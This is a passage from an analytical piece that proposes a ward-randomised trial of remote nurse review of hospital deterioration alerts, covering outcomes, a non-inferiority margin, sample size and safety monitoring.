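The difference between the direct and reviewed groups is the effect of the reviewer, and the difference between the silent and direct groups is the effect of the alerts. All wards would need equally well-staffed rapid response teams. Otherwise, the effects of alerts and staffing would be hard to separate, as they were at Kaiser, where hospitals received alerts and dedicated nurses together. Patients in the silent group would keep their usual protection, as in Mount Sinai's study, where the rapid response team still treated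 patients in units without alerts if they met the standard criteria for deterioration.

Assigning individual patients rather than wards would be simpler and require fewer patients. Escobar's team write that this had recently become feasible, but that they lacked the technical means and the organisation's approval. Individual assignment would also hide alarm fatigue because, unlike with assignment by ward, the same nurses would receive both reviewed and unreviewed alerts.

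The main safety outcome should be death within 30 days among all patients whose score crosses the threshold, whether or not the remote nurse passes the alert on. Calls to the rapid response team and transfers to intensive care are poor measures of harm, since both can rise when care improves. The researchers should also count deaths among patients without alerts, who might receive less attention. They should set the period for counting deaths before the trial starts. In Kaiser's evaluation, researchers planned to measure deaths within 90 days but switched to 30 because colleagues wanted results sooner.

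A margin of 1.9 percentage points would be defensible because it would preserve at least half of the 3.8-point benefit that Kaiser's researchers estimated. Some hospitals may find it too lenient, since it allows up to 19 more deaths per 1,000 alerted patients. At Kaiser's death rate of 15.8%, the formula gives about 7,700 alerted patients per group.

Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, which multiplies the number of patients needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 100 alerted patients per ward and a ρ of 0.01, that number roughly doubles, to 15,500 per group.

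The direct and reviewed groups alone would then need about 31,000 alerted patients. Kaiser's 19 hospitals had roughly 12,300 a year during the evaluation, so a system of that size would need two and a half years for those two groups, and longer if the trial included the silent group. Several hospital systems could run the trial together. The CONCERN trial, which included 60,893 hospital encounters according to Liu, shows that large trials of this kind are practical, although many of those patients were never at high risk.

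The trial should measure burden as total staff minutes per 100 patient-days, including the remote nurses' time, and count interruptions on the wards separately. Each month, independent clinicians would check a random sample of the alerts that the remote nurses had held back, and a safety committee could stop the trial if too many of those alerts were true.

The same trial could test AI summaries by attaching them to a random half of the alerts. The researchers would time the clinicians' decisions, and reviewers with access to the full record would check a sample of the summaries for errors that the clinicians had missed.

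Prior review would be worth adopting if it reduced interruptions on the wards, did not raise total staff time and kept any increase in deaths within the margin. If interruptions fell but total staff time rose, each hospital would have to decide whether the reduction in interruptions justified the cost of the remote nurses.
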